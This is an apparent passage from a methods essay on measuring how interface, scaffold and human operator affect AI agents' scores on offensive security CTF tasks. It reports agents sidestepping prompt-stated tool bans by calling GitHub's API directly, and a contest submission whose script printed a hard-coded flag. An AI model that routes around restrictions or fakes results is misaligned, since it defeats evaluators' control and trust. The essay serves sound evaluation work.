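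This is weak evidence that a screen is worse than a terminal, since no model attempted the same tasks in a terminal. The step limit also had some effect, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about two more tasks when given more steps. The researchers argue that control of the computer was not the main obstacle, because results did not differ significantly between plain screenshots, screenshots with a text outline of the page, and screenshots with marked regions. But the agent had to work through the screen in all three conditions. The test also had little chance of detecting a difference, because no model solved more than four tasks in any condition.

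Ren and colleagues accepted flags that were off by a few characters, because models misread text in images. A CLI agent copies a flag exactly. Anyone comparing CLI agents with models that use a graphical interface has to decide whether to apply the lenient rule to both or count misreading as a weakness of the graphical interface.

### The same abilities in a different form

In the Kali study, one environment had more programs than the other. Several experiments have instead kept the model's abilities roughly equal and changed only how it accesses them. Most of these experiments are about software tasks, and none is about security.

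Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, ran Claude Code and Codex CLI with three sets of tools: the default set, a shell with read-only browsing tools, and a single tool that executes code. Some tasks were computations and others were changes to existing software. Pass rates stayed within three points of each other, and most tasks had the same result in all nine trials, but costs varied much more. In Claude Code, computation tasks cost 24.6% less with the single tool than with the cheapest alternative, while software changes cost 14.4% more, though that increase was within the noise.

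Xu and colleagues also found similar success rates across six designs in 11,700 runs, but the designs changed how reliably a model repeated its successes. The share of tasks that the smallest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, solved in all nine attempts rose from 2.0% to 9.4% when it had separate tools for searching, viewing and editing files as well as a shell. An evaluator who reports Pass^k, the share of tasks solved in all k attempts, could therefore find a difference between two interfaces that would not show in an average score.

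A third group of studies compares command-line tools with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an outside service to give an agent a list of named operations with descriptions. This resembles the difference between a terminal and the fixed menu of tools in a chat product. *MCP vs. CLI* (Hou, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) generated the commands directly from the MCP descriptions, so that both versions could do the same things, and ran 50 long office-style tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded more often with commands than with MCP in a data-heavy environment (17.7% versus 8.5%), but less often in a lighter one (7.3% versus 11.8%). The newer Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 performed about equally well with either.

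For those two models, the interface still affected cost. Opus 4.8 cost $18.90 per solved task with MCP and $25.10 with commands, while GPT-5.5 cost $25.20 with MCP and $12.80 with commands. Hou and colleagues attribute the reversal to the scaffolds, since one saves long outputs to files and the other resends them to the model repeatedly. Their cost figures also imply that only about one run in seven succeeded, so a moderate difference in success rates could have gone unnoticed.

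*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026), however, is a controlled study in which outcomes did not always converge. It gave six models identical actions through MCP and through commands in simulated household, shopping and science environments. On the household tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands. On the shopping tasks, MCP scored higher, at 64.4 to 59.5. The models were mostly small or built for low cost, which fits the finding by Hou and colleagues that weaker models are more sensitive to the interface. Evaluators could reasonably treat the form of the tools as secondary when testing a frontier model, but not when testing a small open-weight model or the economical model on a chat interface's free plan.

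### Removing a tool instead of forbidding it

When a comparison requires a system to go without some tool, saying so in the prompt often fails, as Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*. They attached an MCP server for GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, in 21 agent runs and confirmed each time that it was connected. Six runs used only the MCP tools, six used only shell commands, six mixed the two, and three called no tools. In four of the runs, the agent bypassed both routes and queried GitHub's web API directly. Naming the intended interface in the prompt made no material difference.

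The researchers then changed the configuration. In the command-line condition, they attached no MCP server. In the MCP condition, they gave the server its own credential and pointed the agent's shell at an empty folder, so that any attempt to reach GitHub by command would visibly fail. All 25 command-line runs with recorded tool calls used only the command line. Of 17 MCP runs, 11 used only MCP tools, three also used shell commands, one also used a built-in note-taking tool, and two never called an MCP tool. The separation may have been incomplete because the shell was still available in the MCP condition.

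Instructing an agent not to use a tool sometimes works. Codex has no setting that turns off its file-patching tool, so Yang and colleagues relied on the prompt and measured less than 1% leakage. That figure counts only recorded calls to the forbidden tool and would miss an agent that made the same edit by other means. Such workarounds matter more in a security evaluation, because an agent that should work without web search but can still open a connection may find a published solution.

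Configuration mistakes can also cause errors. In one of the setups that Alier Forment and colleagues tested, the MCP server was given a credential's name instead of its value, so GitHub rejected every call. The run looked like an ordinary partial failure, with a normal cost and no recorded error, and the problem appeared only in the agent's closing message. Before the team fixed it, failed runs seemed to account for more than 40% of the money spent on MCP. Afterwards, they accounted for 12.9%.

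### A procedure for matching tools

The steps below are for a comparison that uses the same model in both products.

1. List what each task needs before running either system. The reference solution is the best guide, since it shows which programs, files and connections a solver uses. Mark separately the tasks that cannot be solved without a live target.

2. Test what each product can do, using the account and plan that the evaluation will use. Have the model print the operating system, start each program on the list, install a package, open a file of the largest size needed and contact a harmless server that the evaluator controls. Keep the output and the date. A model's description of its own tools is not enough, because it may be wrong.

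3. Decide which side to change. Adding tools to the CLI agent is easy, but only the vendor can add most of them to a chat. To isolate the rest of the interface, the evaluator usually has to cut the CLI agent down to what the chat has. This gives a fairer comparison of a weaker system, and it says little about what the model can do when well equipped.

4. Enforce the restriction outside the model. Remove the program from the container, withhold the credential or block the connection at the firewall, then try the forbidden route by hand and confirm that it fails.

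5. Describe each environment accurately in the prompt. The Cybench prompt in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tells the model that it has a Kali Linux shell and may install more software. Pasted unchanged into a web chat, the same words would be false, and the model could waste its attempt looking for programs that are not there.

6. Run the known solution against the target before each session. The Cybench team wrote a solution script for every puzzle and an automatic check that each server is up. If the test equipment caused a failure, fix the fault and repeat the run. If a limit of the product caused it, keep the failure when the question is about the product.

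7. Read the logs for the tools that each system in fact used, and report those alongside the tools it had.

With enough budget, a third condition separates the tools from everything else. The evaluator runs the CLI agent twice, once with its full set of tools and once with only those that the chat has:

S(CLI, full) − S(chat) = [S(CLI, full) − S(CLI, chat's tools)] + [S(CLI, chat's tools) − S(chat)]

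The first bracket is the effect of the extra tools within the CLI agent. The second covers the remaining differences, including the scaffold and the operator.

If the chat cannot be changed and there is no budget for a third condition, the evaluator can still split the score by what the tasks require. In the invented comparison above, the CLI agent solved 24 of 40 tasks and the web chat solved 14. Suppose 15 of those 40 tasks need a live server that the chat cannot reach.

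| | CLI agent | Web chat | Solved only by CLI agent | Solved only by web chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tasks with a live server | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 25 tasks without one | 16 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| All 40 | 24 | 14 | 12 | 2 |

The CLI agent's 25-point lead amounts to 10 tasks, eight of which the chat interface had no means of solving. On the other 25 tasks, the agent scores 64% and the chat interface 56%. Only one system solved each of six of these tasks, the agent solving four and the chat interface two. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.69 for that split, compared with 0.013 for the full set. The full set is more relevant to a buyer choosing between the products, while the 25 tasks are more relevant to whether the chat interface makes the model worse at puzzles it can attempt, though they are too few to settle that question.

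## Separating the scaffold from the model

Two systems with the same model and the same tools can still get different scores because their scaffolds differ. Zhang and colleagues, in their case for disclosing the harness, describe an agent run as a loop. Let s(t) stand for everything the system has stored by step t, a(t) for the model's next action and o(t) for the output of that action:

a(t) ~ π( · | c(s(t)) ), and s(t+1) = C(s(t), a(t), o(t))

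The model, π, draws its next action from a distribution that depends only on c(s(t)), the part of the stored state that the scaffold puts into the prompt. The scaffold's other function, C, combines the action and its output into the next state. If the scaffold cuts the decisive line from an error message, even a very capable model cannot use that line unless it runs the command again.

### What a scaffold can change

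Scaffolds handle slow commands differently. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models on 642 software tasks in three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent gives the model a single shell tool and kills any command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode have no such limit. In a CTF task, a two-minute search for a key would finish in Pi but fail in mini-swe-agent unless the model ran it in the background. Pi and OpenCode also gave the agent a different version of Node, a program for running JavaScript, from the one the grader used, and 13 runs were lost because of the mismatch.

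Error handling seems to matter too. Zhang and colleagues tested the model GLM-5.1 in three harnesses they had built. It scored 52.5% in the simplest, which did nothing when a tool call failed, and 56.5% in the second, which retried the call and compressed the context. It scored 65.5% in the third, which also checked the model's work at each step, looked for repeated actions and could go back to one of the last ten states. Based on the logs, the researchers attribute the last increase mainly to the checking and recovery. But each harness added several features at once, so the effect of the retries alone is unknown.

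Stopping rules affect how a system fails. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. When Goose failed, it mostly stopped without committing to a wrong solution. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its 40 turns, while OpenCode, which had no turn limit, more often ran out of time. These tendencies appeared with both models. In a CTF contest that doesn't penalise wrong flags, a scaffold that gives up early is at a disadvantage to one that keeps guessing, but the extra wrong answers would make more work for anyone who has to check them.

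Some scaffolds use extra copies of the model to supervise the first. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, built three agents for web CTF tasks, all with GPT-5. In the simplest, one copy of the model did everything. The second added an evaluator, which could block an action before it ran and ask for a better one. The third also had a planner, which explored the target and wrote a plan for the other two copies. Each agent attempted 30 tasks three times. Each solved 19 tasks at least once, so adding the evaluator and planner did not increase the number of tasks solved. It did make success more repeatable, as the number of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 12 to 14 to 16.

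### One model in three coding agents

The security comparison by Dhakal and colleagues is the most useful for this purpose because it held the model fixed and published costs as well as scores. They ran Codex and two open-source CLI agents, OpenCode and Pi, on 104 web puzzles from a public benchmark by the security company XBOW. All three agents used GPT-5 at the same reasoning setting, in the same Kali Linux environment, with the same cap of $0.75 per puzzle.

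| | Codex | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, first pass | 70 | 57 | 58 |
| Solved, second pass | 70 | 54 | 46 |
| Solved at least once | 81 | 67 | 65 |
| Solved both times | 59 | 44 | 39 |
| Cost of one pass | $27.71 | $11.93 | $12.00 |
| Average cost of a solved puzzle | $0.150 | $0.067 | $0.060 |
| Average cost of a failed puzzle | $0.505 | $0.170 | $0.171 |

In the first pass, Codex's lead was larger than chance would readily explain (McNemar's test, p = 0.015 against OpenCode and p = 0.023 against Pi). Averaged over both passes, the solve rates were 67.3% for Codex, 53.4% for OpenCode and 50.0% for Pi, a range of 17 points with the same model.

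The agents had equal spending caps, which allowed up to $78 per pass, but Codex spent about a third of that and the others less than a sixth. The difference was largest on failed puzzles, where OpenCode and Pi typically stopped with more than three-quarters of their allowance unspent. This could be seen as a flaw in the comparison or as its main finding, since the scaffold controls when an agent stops. An estimate of what GPT-5 can do, though, depends on what would happen if the cheaper agents continued.

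In the published figures, two passes of OpenCode cost $23.86 and solved 67 puzzles at least once, while one pass of Codex cost $27.71 and solved 70. At about equal spending, OpenCode therefore trails Codex by three puzzles, down from 13 after one pass, and Pi trails by five, down from 12. This suggests that much of Codex's advantage comes from persistence, and that a user could get most of it by running a cheaper agent a second time.

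Codex may also have had an advantage because OpenAI made both it and the model. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the comparison with models from other companies.

They tested instructions separately by giving Codex two prompts about security work. Codex solved 64 puzzles in the first pass and 58 in the second with a detailed task prompt, and 60 and 68 with a rewritten system prompt. With the default prompt, it solved 70 both times and cost about $5 less per pass. The evidence against the detailed prompt is fairly consistent, but the system prompt is harder to judge because its two passes differed by eight puzzles and the second came within two of the default. Neither prompt helped, which fits the Kali study's results with extra instructions.

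### Purpose-built systems and newer models

Dhakal and colleagues designed their study to measure how much specialised security scaffolds add. They define the architecture residual as the published score of a specialised system minus the average single-pass score of a plain coding agent using the closest available model.

| Specialised system | Model | Its published score | Codex, average pass | Residual | Codex, either of two passes |
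|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |

MAPTA divides the work between a coordinator, an agent that runs commands and an agent that checks each exploit. PentestGPT V2 has 38 tools, estimates how hard a task is and searches through a tree of possible attacks. Both did better than a single pass of Codex but worse than two passes combined. MAPTA's run cost $21.38, against about $55 for the two Codex passes, so its specialised design seems to have improved efficiency.

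These residuals are less certain than the comparison of the three CLI agents. The researchers took the specialised systems' scores from other papers rather than running the systems themselves. They also repaired about 40 of the puzzles, so their copy of the benchmark differs from the ones the other teams used. Effort settings and spending limits were also unequal.

Newer models changed the score more than any of the scaffolds did. In Codex with its default prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 84 and 82 puzzles in two runs, and GPT-5.5 solved 96 both times. The average rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The researchers raised the spending cap with each model, to $1.50 and then $5, but GPT-5.5 kept most of its lead even within GPT-5's cap. Someone comparing a new specialised system running GPT-5.5 with an older one running GPT-5 could easily credit the system's design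 for a gain of this size that came from the model.

### Five scaffolds on 33 Cybench puzzles

In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model, alias2-mini, in five scaffolds on 33 of the Cybench puzzles. Each scaffold ran once per puzzle in a Kali Linux container, with the benchmark's time estimate as the limit. Claude Code and Codex CLI solved 15 each, Mistral's coding agent Vibe and a small scaffold called GCAI solved 10 each, and a framework called CAI solved seven.

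Claude Code and Codex solved nearly the same puzzles, with 14 in common, even though neither was built for alias2-mini and the team had to translate messages between each product and the model. CAI probably scored low partly because it had a small set of tools and each run was capped at $10 and 100 turns. It issued 386 commands in the whole test, while Claude Code issued 8,370. GCAI instead kept restarting until time ran out, spending many hours on puzzles it never solved.

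Seven of the paper's eight authors work at Alias Robotics, which makes the model, the CAI and GCAI scaffolds, and the CSI system that combines scaffolds. The company's scaffolds came last or joint third, so commercial interest doesn't seem to have distorted the ranking in its favour. The company has a more direct interest in the paper's conclusion that the best scaffold is a combination of several. Four scaffolds together solved 17 puzzles, and 19 when they could exchange notes through a shared file.

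But using four scaffolds also means making four attempts, so the gain from 15 to 17 puzzles might come from repetition alone. Nobody ran one scaffold four times under the main test's conditions. In a separate test with more generous limits, alias2-mini solved 16 of the same puzzles in three attempts. The two extra puzzles attributed to sharing notes were solved in a single run.

The paper also has inconsistent figures. An appendix lists 18, 20, 17 and 19 solves for Claude Code, Codex, GCAI and CAI, which conflicts with the main results. The higher counts may date from before a fix to the anti-cheating measures. The main results list a total cost of $727 for CAI, more than twice the $330 maximum for 33 runs capped at $10 each. The solve counts in the main results are the safest figures to use because they match the paper's puzzle-by-puzzle list.

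### The same 19 from different conditions

Bouchari and colleagues also ran Claude Code on their 30 web tasks from the XBOW set. It solved 19, as many as each of their purpose-built agents. They conclude that general-purpose agents are strong baselines for security work. The result supports this, although the agents did not run under equal conditions.

Claude Code ran with Claude Opus 4.5 and had one attempt per task, because the subscription's usage limits allowed only about three tasks a day. The other agents ran with GPT-5 and had three attempts, of which the best counted. In a single attempt, they solved an average of 15, 16.7 and 17.7 tasks, fewer than Claude Code. But Claude Code used a different model, so its lead is little evidence about the scaffold. All runs had a 50-step limit, and Claude Code averaged 45.5 steps, so the limit may have cut off some attempts that could have succeeded.

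Claude Code and the agent with a planner failed on mostly the same kinds of task. Both failed at some attacks that run a script in a victim's browser because neither had a browser. Both also looked for familiar technical flaws when the weakness was in an application's business rules. Changing the scaffold could provide a browser, but it might do little for the second problem.

### Wiz's grid, and an older benchmark

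The cloud-security company Wiz tested several models in combination with several coding agents. Its *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* describes a benchmark of 257 challenges in five areas: finding unknown flaws, spotting known kinds of flaw in source code, and attacking programming interfaces, websites and cloud systems. Agents work in containers without internet access, and the best of three runs counts. The table shows overall scores from Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* for three of the models.

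| | Claude Code | OpenCode | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 36.8% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 15.5% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.6% | 12.2% | 7.2% |

Opus 4.6 scored 10.8 points higher overall in Claude Code than in OpenCode, but the gap varied greatly by type of task. On known flaws in source code, it scored 49.4% in Claude Code and 15.1% in OpenCode. On web CTF tasks, it scored 41.9% in both. Since the overall score is the average of five areas, source code alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap. An evaluator who used only web CTF tasks would have found no difference between the two scaffolds for this model.

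Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each did best in their own vendor's agent, with GPT-5.2 reaching 24.3% in Codex. Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well in Claude Code, so an agent from another company need not be a handicap. But it did much worse in OpenCode, scoring 15.8% on the programming-interface tasks, compared with 84.2% in Claude Code. The drop is so steep that a fault in the connection between model and scaffold seems at least as likely as a weakness in the scaffold's design. Transcripts would help to determine which was responsible.

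Wiz sells security products, and its results table appears to contain an error. The overall scores for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash exactly equal their scores on source-code flaws, which is very unlikely because the overall score is an average of five areas. The scores for the three models discussed earlier do not have this problem.

*BountyBench* (2025) had already shown that a scaffold good at one kind of security work may be worse at another. It used real vulnerabilities for which companies offered rewards. Codex CLI patched 90% of them but exploited only 32.5%, and Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Three simpler agents that the researchers built patched 45–60% and exploited 40–67.5%. The models varied along with the scaffolds, so the results don't isolate the effect of either, and all the models are now well behind the frontier.

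### Why estimates of the effect disagree

Some researchers report very large scaffold effects outside security. Zhang and colleagues cite Holistic Agent Leaderboard results on a set of software repairs, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold made for software work and 34% in a general one. GPT-5 dropped from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points.

Other studies found that the scaffold had little effect on performance. Vats and Golev found that changing the scaffold moved solve rates by 0 to 8 points, although it changed the number of tokens per solved task by up to fortyfold. Dan and colleagues found that the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. They attributed 0.3% of the variation in results to the scaffold. METR found no advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds, consistent with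 its earlier tests on other models.

Part of this disagreement is about units. The 0.3% is a share of the variance in single runs, each of which either succeeds or fails. Most of that variance comes from task difficulty (32%) and differences between individual runs (65%). Suppose one scaffold solves 45% of tasks and another solves 55%. The variance of a single outcome is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each scaffold is 0.05 from the average, so the scaffold contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, or 1% of the total. A ten-point difference, enough to reorder most leaderboards, therefore sounds negligible when a paper reports it as a share of variance.

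Researchers can avoid this by averaging over tasks first. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, splits the average score y of model m in harness h into four parts:

y(m,h) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m,h)

Here μ is the overall average, α(m) is the model's deviation from it, β(h) is the harness's deviation from it, and γ(m,h) is the interaction between model and harness. Across four environments, the harness accounted for 5% to 25% of the variance and the model for 36% to 73%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

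These shares depend heavily on which models a study includes. Applying the formula to the nine Wiz scores above attributes 56% of the variance to the model, 17% to the scaffold and 27% to their interaction. If we drop GPT-5.2, the weakest of the three models, the model's share falls to 0.2%, while the scaffold's rises to 47% and the interaction's to 53%. The scaffold's share therefore looks larger when the models are closely matched, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, than when a study mixes strong and weak models.

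The choice of scaffolds matters in the same way. Vats and Golev gave their three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt, including shared instructions for debugging and testing. Mature coding agents that all have a shell, a good prompt and a sensible loop may differ little in other respects. Large effects tend to come from comparing a specialised scaffold with a general one, or a full scaffold with a deliberately bare one.

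Easy tasks can hide a scaffold's effect. Dan and colleagues repaired a benchmark on which frontier systems now solve nearly everything, and most of their scaffold runs succeeded on more than 95% of tasks. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in Pi, a gap of 22 percentage points, compared with 7.5 on the full set. The stronger models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, differed by only one and four tasks, respectively, between their best and worst scaffolds. More capable models therefore seem to depend less on their scaffold on this benchmark, though Starace's results on harder general-assistant questions did not support that as a rule.

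Security tasks may be more sensitive to budget than the software tasks in these studies. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that success at offensive tasks keeps rising as an agent spends more, whereas the strongest models reach nearly their full score on a defensive task within about 20 tool calls. A scaffold that stops early would therefore lose more on CTF puzzles than on investigating an attack. The XBOW results fit this well, since the two agents that spent less on failures solved fewer puzzles.

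Finally, some of the reported effects are mostly noise. Vats and Golev used 50 tasks, so each task is worth two points, and their largest gap was 8 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks changed by 27 points between two scaffolds, but that is only four of 15 tasks. Pi's score on the XBOW puzzles fell by 12 points between two passes with the same model and scaffold. Any single-pass comparison that finds a gap of that size should be repeated before anyone tries to explain the gap.

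For security work, I expect a difference of zero to about 20 points between current, mature CLI agents when the model works properly in each.

The 17-point range in the XBOW study is near the top of that span, and the tie between Claude Code and Codex on the Cybench puzzles is at the bottom. The span is too wide for evaluators to correct scores by a standard amount, so they have to measure the effect for their own models and tasks.

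### The plain-agent baseline

A plain-agent baseline is a run of the same model on the same tasks in a general coding agent with no security-specific features. Dhakal and colleagues argue that researchers should credit a security architecture with a gain only if it beats this baseline at a comparable budget. They reason that much web hacking is ordinary programming, in which one writes a script, runs it, reads the output and revises. A coding agent already does this, so comparing a specialised system with a bare chat model would credit the system's design with gains that come from having a shell and a loop.

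The baseline must be a strong agent. Dhakal and colleagues used Codex, the best of their three agents, and got a residual of 9.6 points for MAPTA. With Pi as the baseline, the same MAPTA results would have given a residual of 26.9 points. An evaluator should therefore try two or three plain agents on practice tasks and use the best as the baseline.

The plain agent also needs the same total spending as the system under test, including repeated attempts. If the specialised system costs twice as much per task, the plain agent should get a second attempt, at least on tasks where a solver can verify the answer. Running both systems on the same copy of the benchmark avoids the uncertainty of relying on published scores and produces the task-by-task results that McNemar's test requires.

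Dhakal and colleagues suggest treating a residual of up to 5 points as practically no difference, 5 to 15 points as a possible benefit that needs closer analysis, and more than 15 points as a substantial advantage. These bands are convenient cutoffs that don't account for sample size. With 40 tasks, a 5-point difference is two tasks, and even a 15-point difference could be due to chance.

In a comparison between a CLI agent and a web chat, Claude Code or Codex is one of the systems under test, so the baseline should be a simpler scaffold. METR's ReAct scaffold and mini-swe-agent are both suitable because they do little more than pass commands and output back and forth. The evaluator runs the same model in one of these scaffolds, with the same tools as the chat, on the tasks the chat can attempt.

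Suppose the plain loop and Claude Code both solve 60% of those tasks and the web chat solves 45%. Claude Code's design probably doesn't explain its lead, because the plain loop did equally well. The evaluator should look for the cause in the chat, such as its instructions, its limits on running time or the person operating it. If the plain loop instead solves only 45%, the features that Claude Code adds to the loop are the more likely explanation, and the evaluator can test them by switching them off one at a time.

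## Accounting for the person at the keyboard

An evaluator can switch off a scaffold's features one at a time but cannot remove the operator from a web chat. The web chat score therefore depends on both the person and the model, and a different person might have scored much higher or lower with the same model. A CLI agent may need no human input after the first prompt, so the person's influence comes mostly from setting up the run.

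Suppose people solve 30% of some tasks alone and 35% with a model in a web chat, while the same model solves 60% running unattended in a CLI agent. The uplift from the chat is only 5 points, even though the model can solve most of the tasks. A small uplift is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks skill, and a high agent score doesn't predict how well people will do with the model in a chat.

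### Autonomy levels at CSAW

The interface doesn't show how much a person contributed. Someone can supervise a CLI agent command by command, and a web chat with a code sandbox may recover a flag from a single message. In *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe the human role separately from the interface. For the AI-assisted solving contest they organise at CSAW, a student-run security event, they define three levels of autonomy with different evidence for each.

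| Level | What people do during solving | What the team must submit |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Share decisions with the model, write prompts and run the tools | Complete conversation logs, intermediate outputs, proof of the flag and a short report |
| Autonomous | Start, stop or watch the agent, without making decisions for it | An unaltered record of the agent's thoughts, actions and observations, with all code and data |
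| Hybrid | Step in at chosen points and leave the rest to the agent | Conversation logs, agent records and code, with each handover made explicit |

The organisers give credit for a correct flag only if the record shows where it came from, and they ban public write-ups and outside code. They rejected eight submissions in 2024 and 2025. In one, a script did sensible calculations on a cryptography puzzle but then printed a hard-coded flag. In another, a supposedly autonomous agent was given a prompt that named the weaknesses to exploit, so the judges could not tell what it would have found alone.

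In the main 2025 contest, teams had ten days for 16 puzzles and chose their own level of autonomy. The 17 human-in-the-loop teams solved an average of 2.7 puzzles, although the paper's counts for individual puzzles imply 3.2. The two autonomous teams averaged 5.5, and the three hybrid teams averaged 7.7. Xi and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to autonomy, since teams with more security and engineering experience probably chose the more autonomous methods. The averages also cover only the 22 teams with a valid solve, out of 38 that took part.

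The 17 teams also don't represent web chat users, since about a fifth of the human-in-the-loop teams used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. The humans in these teams sometimes contributed little. In 29 of 48 conversations from their logs, the person left both the search for the flaw and the plan to the model, and these conversations averaged fewer than two rounds. GPT-5.2 classified the conversations, and human reviewers agreed with it on 12 of the 15 they checked.

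### A live contest with a chat assistant

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied people and agents on the same new puzzles. They hosted a 24-hour university contest with 95 players, 41 of whom joined the study and received accounts for CTFriend, a chat assistant that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. The 17 puzzles were worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points each, for a total of 7,700.

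The researchers also tested four autonomous agents with each of these models. One was Claude Code, and two were research agents from the NYU and Cybench projects. The fourth, run by its developers, was a proprietary agent that had done well in an AI-only contest. Each agent had up to three attempts per puzzle, with a higher spending limit each time. The table gives the number of puzzles solved out of 17.

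| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average solve rate | 48.5% | 35.3% | 14.7% |

With Sonnet 4.5, the proprietary agent earned 4,900 points, enough for second place on the human scoreboard. Claude Code earned 4,600 and tied with a human team for third. The leading run cost about $96 in API fees (the paper gives both $96.32 and $95.32) and took roughly four hours to reach its score. Its average times per puzzle add up to nearly 15 hours across the 17 puzzles, presumably because they include time spent on failures.

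Tang and colleagues conclude from 2,299 messages by 38 participants that people's prompting, more than the model's reasoning, often limited the results. Before the contest, 80% expected to work by trial and error with the assistant, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole puzzle with a request such as "solve this". Among the tasks that participants brought to the assistant and that had a known outcome, those with more AI experience succeeded in 62%, compared with 27% for those with little. The better players told the model what they had noticed and included relevant error messages and program output.

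Many participants did little more than copy commands and output back and forth. After the assistant suggested a command, participants took a median of 23 seconds to return its output, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands after reading them. The puzzles' author, who reviewed some of the logs, thought these users were just acting as the link between the AI and the computer.

The only tool the appendix describes for the chat assistant searches a knowledge base of PDF and text documents, and the appendix doesn't mention a shell. Claude Code and the proprietary agent could run commands and install programs. Part of what looks like a prompting bottleneck may therefore be due to the chat assistant's lack of a shell. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to give the chat assistant a shell or relay the agents' prompts through the chat by hand.

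The comparison also favoured the agents because Claude Code's score comes from the best of six prompt variants. The scoreboard included players outside the study, so second place doesn't mean the agent beat all but one team of CTFriend users. Nobody randomly assigned players to work without CTFriend, so the contest can't show how much it helped.

The measure of AI experience is also imperfect, because participants reported how many security challenges they had solved with AI, which partly measures their security skill. A single researcher labelled all the conversations, though relabelling 50 logs three weeks later gave reasonably consistent results. The claim that novices gained nothing from repeatedly resubmitting a puzzle is less secure. The main text gives 13% as the success rate for this behaviour, but the appendix defines the same figure as the share that coincided with failure.

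### What two late interventions added

After the autonomous runs, Tang and colleagues asked the proprietary agent's developers to retry the five puzzles it had failed, with a person watching and stepping in. The agent solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700, enough to have won the contest.

One of these puzzles involved a program that opens a window, but the agent's sandbox had no display. The agent used its whole budget trying to make the program run. A person experienced in reverse engineering told it to study the code without running it, supplied a word list that a firewall had blocked, and later asked it to look at more of the code. The agent then recovered the flag.

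One of those three interventions, supplying the file, repaired the test environment, which an evaluator could have done for every system beforehand. The other two changed how the agent approached the puzzle, which took expertise. The developers also knew which puzzles the agent had failed, and nobody gave the agent the same extra time without human help. The agent solved two more puzzles with help, but some of that gain may have come from the repaired environment or from having another attempt.

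### RAND's trial and retest

A randomised trial removes the problem of people choosing their own tools. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one conducted at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, and commissioned by AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people had eight hours to attempt security challenges, half with AI and half without. Those with AI used it as a chatbot, and the models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

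The trial measured how many people completed each of three attack chains. Its estimates of uplift from AI were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI.

These results don't rule out a real effect. If there were 40 novices in each group and about half finished the easiest chain, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 22 points either way, so an 18-point gain would not be statistically significant. The harder chains are even less informative, because a test that almost nobody passes can't distinguish small uplift from none. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, and the researchers suggest that it gave them basic skills or the motivation to continue.

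Refusals also affected the pairs' results. Half of the AI group met at least one refusal, and a fifth of the group needed three or more follow-up messages. A refusal can depend on the operator as well as the product. In the university contest, 91% of the errors caused by safety restrictions occurred in the logs of people new to AI. One of them had asked for a target's social security number without explaining that it was part of a puzzle. Evaluators can record what the person wrote before and after a refusal separately from deciding how to score it.

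RAND then tried the same challenges with Claude Code. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with hung processes.

The interface, the model generation and the operators all changed between the two studies, so we can't assume that Claude Code caused the whole improvement. These three factors, with two values each, have eight possible combinations, and RAND's published results cover only two.

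| Operator | Interface | 2025 models | Claude 4.6 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial participants | Chatbot | Nearly all failed the harder chains | Not run |
| Trial participants | Claude Code | Not run | Not run |
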